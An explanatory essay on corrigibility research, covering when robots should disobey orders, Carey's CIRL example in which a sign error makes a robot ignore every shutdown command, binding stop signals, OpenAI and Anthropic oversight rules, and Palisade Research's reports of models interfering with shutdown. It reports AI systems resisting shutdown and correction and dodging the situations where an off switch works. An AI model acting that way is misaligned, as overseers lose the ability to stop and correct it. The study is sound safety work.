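People sometimes give bad orders, and a robot that follows all of them can't do better than the person giving them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that uses orders as evidence of what someone wants, then does whatever seems best for that person. They prove that, with a correct model of the person, the ideal version of this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes errs. As the robot learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are right.

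A wrong model can reverse this advantage. In simulations, robots whose models omitted some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few, although extra features also give the robot more ways to explain a correction wrongly.

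They also prove that their robot follows an order only if the ordered action is the best choice under at least one objective it can consider. This can rule out an order to stop. Suppose a robot represents only a cup's height, and can raise the cup, hold it still or lower it. It should raise the cup if higher is better and lower it if lower is better, so holding still is never the single best choice. If someone orders the robot to hold still because a child has run under the arm, the robot will treat the order as a mistake, even if the person repeats it.

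A system that modifies itself might start treating corrections as noise after people have tested it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that such a system could discard concepts like consent or harm because they don't improve its score on a narrow task. The system would then treat corrections about consent as noise or as isolated exceptions. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

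Milli and colleagues propose checking for missing features by looking for disagreement between the robot and the person, whereas the β estimate described earlier uses wasted effort. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. With the right features, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

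The check can fail if the robot misunderstands its orders. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose software represents two actions as one. If those actions are shutting down and carrying on, the robot records every order to shut down as an order to carry on. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the check, and from then on it ignores every shutdown order.

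### How a sign error disables the off switch

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to achieve a person's goal, which only the person knows. In Carey's main example, a single programming error removes the robot's incentive to defer.

The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which, so a working robot has a good reason to listen. But there is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54 instead. Both values are higher than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

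Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because being off is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. The robot assumes that people nearly always give the best order and otherwise choose at random. Since shutting down isn't the best order in any case it considers possible, it can only explain the command as a random error.

The robot has the sign error and faces the −50 outcome in 5% of cases, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever orders they give.

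If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But it works only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the command is available, because a faulty robot will avoid them if it can.

Changing the robot's rewards doesn't reliably fix this. A large reward for shutting down makes a working robot shut down too. Another option is to give the robot a reward for shutting down that exactly equals what it would otherwise have expected to receive from that point on. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

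Carey chose the numbers, so the example shows that this failure is possible but not how likely it is. However, its assumption that designers make mistakes is realistic, and such mistakes are part of the reason to have an off switch. Carey recommends a small, separate module that monitors for shutdown commands and can override everything else, with code simple enough to verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

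### Should a stop signal be binding?

One position is that a system should infer the intent behind everything a person does, including pressing the off switch. The results on imperfect obedience support this if the system's model of the person is good enough.

The opposing position is that a system should always obey stop and correction signals, whatever the person seems to have meant, and should infer intent only to decide what to learn. This fits an influential definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The creators' view, not the system's, therefore determines what counts as a correction.

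According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), earlier work tried to protect the stop signal through the learning rule, the utility function, or the game between person and machine. That paper instead keeps the off switch outside the values the machine learns. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a formulation by Elliott Thornley that requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button and otherwise to pursue its goals competently.

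| Case | Infer intent for everything | Binding stop, inferred lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental press | Carries on if it recognizes the accident | Stops needlessly but learns nothing |
| Child at the controls | Can overrule the child | Stops safely but doesn't hand over control |
| Impostor | Can refuse if it recognizes the impostor | Stops unless a separate check rejects the command |

If someone presses the stop button by accident, a system that infers whether the press was deliberate can do better than one that always stops, but usually not by much, because a needless stop tends to do little harm and the person can restart the system.

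The child is a harder case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the toddler a big red off switch. Designers can deal with much of this without requiring the car to judge what the toddler meant. They can decide who can reach the switch and have it make the car pull over instead of stopping in traffic.

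In Milli and colleagues' example, a child accidentally switches a car to manual driving. This differs from a stop because it gives control to someone who can't drive. A sensible binding rule would cover commands to do less, such as stopping or slowing down, but not every command that hands over control. Such a rule might not cover the owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, even though the car should defer to her. It could do so by checking that she is an authorized driver, without judging whether she is right about the snow.

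An impostor can do serious harm with a binding stop, for example by halting every delivery robot in a hospital, so the system needs a way to verify who is entitled to stop it. A key or password can establish this outside the learned model, but nothing similar can establish a person's intent. If the model itself judges who is entitled, it could still escape correction by misclassifying a legitimate stop that conflicts with its goals as an impostor's. A physical emergency button probably shouldn't require a password, since the nearest person may be a stranger.

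Better inference wouldn't always resolve these cases. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even when a person chooses nearly perfectly, their action can leave a robot unsure of their goal if it is also among the best choices under another goal. Suppose pressing stop is the only good response to a spill, but one of two equally good ways to get the robot's attention. If the robot initially considers both explanations equally likely, a press raises the probability of a spill from 50% to only 67%.

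Binding stops also make faults easier to recognize. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* argues that if a system has complicated goals, people can't treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning. An ignored stop means that something is wrong if a robot must always stop, but it might mean either good judgment or a dangerous fault if the robot is allowed to ignore mistaken stops.

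The binding rule is better wherever the system can stop safely. Its errors mostly waste time, while inference can fail because of the same fault that led someone to try to stop the system. Where stopping is dangerous, the binding response should be a prearranged fallback of the kind described earlier.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec comes close to the binding position. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the August version, the revision adds a principle on supporting human oversight and correction. The principle has the highest level of authority, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. Models must cooperate with authorized monitoring, evaluation, modification, replacement and shutdown, and must obey instructions to pause or abandon a task. They may not hide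 relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring, even indirectly.

The text also states that a model can be wrong even when it is sure, and that its judgment doesn't take priority over legitimate decisions by the people responsible for governing it. A model that disagrees should raise its concerns through proper channels where they exist. The August version already included an instruction not to aim at avoiding shutdown, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight. Mowshowitz welcomed the new section and noted a rule against getting around restrictions by delegating the work.

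Under the Model Spec, models should still infer what people mean by ordinary requests. In one of its examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate cake. Placing the order would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would apply it too strictly. The model should instead ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding.

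Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) gives the highest priority to being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of development. Claude may disagree openly and decline to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent. But if an appropriate person or body tries to stop an action or pause the model, Claude shouldn't resist by illegitimate means such as lying or sabotage.

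The constitution also covers a version of the impostor problem. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it shouldn't resist being shut down or retrained. One reason is that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to resist based on its own judgment about who is in charge. For everyday requests, the constitution says Claude should scrutinize requests to unlock new behavior more than requests to be more careful, so a false claim of authority matters less when it only makes Claude more cautious.

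Both companies still leave some judgment to the model, because it must interpret words such as "authorized" and "appropriate". A written rule also differs from the separate, verified module that Carey recommended. The companies train their models to follow these documents, so a fault in what a model has learned could also affect how it applies the rule on stopping. OpenAI states that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

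### Misread or resisted?

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that several leading models sometimes kept working after being told to allow a shutdown, and in some cases interfered with the shutdown. Researchers disagreed about whether the models had resisted the instruction or misread it.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models had misread their instructions, because they also had a task to finish and nothing told them clearly which instruction took priority. When the two researchers made the priority explicit, the models they tested complied. Palisade's team agreed that wording mattered a great deal, but reported that some models still interfered with shutdown after a clear instruction. In the title of their 2026 journal paper, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish attribute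 the behavior to incomplete tasks.

If a model complies more often once someone clarifies an instruction, it may have misunderstood the original wording, or it may have understood it all along and weighed it against finishing the task. Interference after an unambiguous instruction is harder to explain as misreading, but it doesn't establish that a model is trying to preserve itself, because training that rewards finished tasks could produce the same behavior. Tests in more varied situations might help separate these explanations, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test.

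If models keep working because they misread the instruction, developers can specify more clearly that stopping comes first. If models understand it and continue anyway, developers need to change what training rewards. Neither remedy is enough for someone who needs to stop an agent right now, since they will probably type "stop" without explaining how it ranks against the agent's other instructions. They need a control that works even if the model misunderstands them.
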